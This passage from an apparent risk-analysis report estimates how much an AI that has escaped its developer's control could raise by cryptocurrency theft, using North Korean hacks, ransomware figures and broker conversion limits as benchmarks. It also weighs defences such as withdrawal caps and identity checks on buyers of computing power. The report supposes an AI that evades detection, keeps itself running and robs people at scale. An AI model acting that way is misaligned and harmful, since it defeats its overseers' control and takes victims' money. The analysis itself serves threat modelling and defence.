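The frozen share is higher in the high case because a huge theft gets immediate attention and may include a lot of stablecoins. This doesn't affect the first-year result, because even if companies froze only 4%, the AI would have more coins than the brokers could convert. Doubling the amount stolen wouldn't change it either, though it would leave more for later years. In the high case as it stands, about $1.6 billion would remain unconverted after a year.

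Brokers are therefore the main limit for a very successful thief. If the AI could buy everything it wanted directly with cryptocurrency, this limit would largely disappear. The Bybit hackers turned ether into bitcoin at about $46 million a day, fast enough to process $4.1 billion in three months. With the same costs and the same guess about spending, the AI could then spend about $3.5 billion in the first year. Tighter identity checks on people who buy computing power could reduce that amount considerably, even if they didn't prevent the theft.

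In the low case, the limit is how much the AI can steal. If it could run 100 operations of that size at once, it would have about $400 million to spend. But it would have to rob more than 200,000 people a year without its copies interfering with each other or drawing attention to one another.

The high case is an upper limit only for an AI about as capable as North Korea's best hackers. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a much more capable system, which could hack software worldwide and quickly generate vast wealth. A record of thefts by people can't show how much such a system could raise.

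### How typical is North Korea?

Choosing North Korea as the precedent makes the high case look more likely than it is, because North Korea is the most successful of many cryptocurrency thieves. By TRM's figures, it accounted for 85% of all hacking losses in 2026, while all other thieves together accounted for about $1.3 billion.

Most criminal hackers earn far less than North Korea's. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ten-person ransomware gang that attacks 200 organisations a year, succeeds 6.4% of the time and receives an average ransom of $165,000. The gang takes in $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. North Korea stole about 3,500 times as much in 2026.

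Even ransoms that make the news are small compared with North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists payments of $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026.

An outlaw AI that had stayed out of its developer's control for a year would also differ from a typical criminal, because it would already have shown that it could avoid detection and keep itself running. That makes it less likely to raise an amount near the bottom of the range, but many outlaw AIs might not last a year.

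### Would better defences lower the ceiling?

Cryptocurrency firms usually fix the weakness that let the thieves in, as Sky Mavis did after the Ronin theft. These repairs have not stopped the total North Korea has stolen from rising, because its hackers can switch to another firm or method. An AI could do the same, so past improvements are a weak reason to expect it to fail.

Defences could improve, especially if firms use AI to find weaknesses before thieves do. For example, a withdrawal limit of $1 billion an hour would have held the main part of the Binance theft to about $330 million. An AI would then need more than 20 such thefts to reach the $7.4 billion in the high case, and each would give investigators another chance to find its machines.
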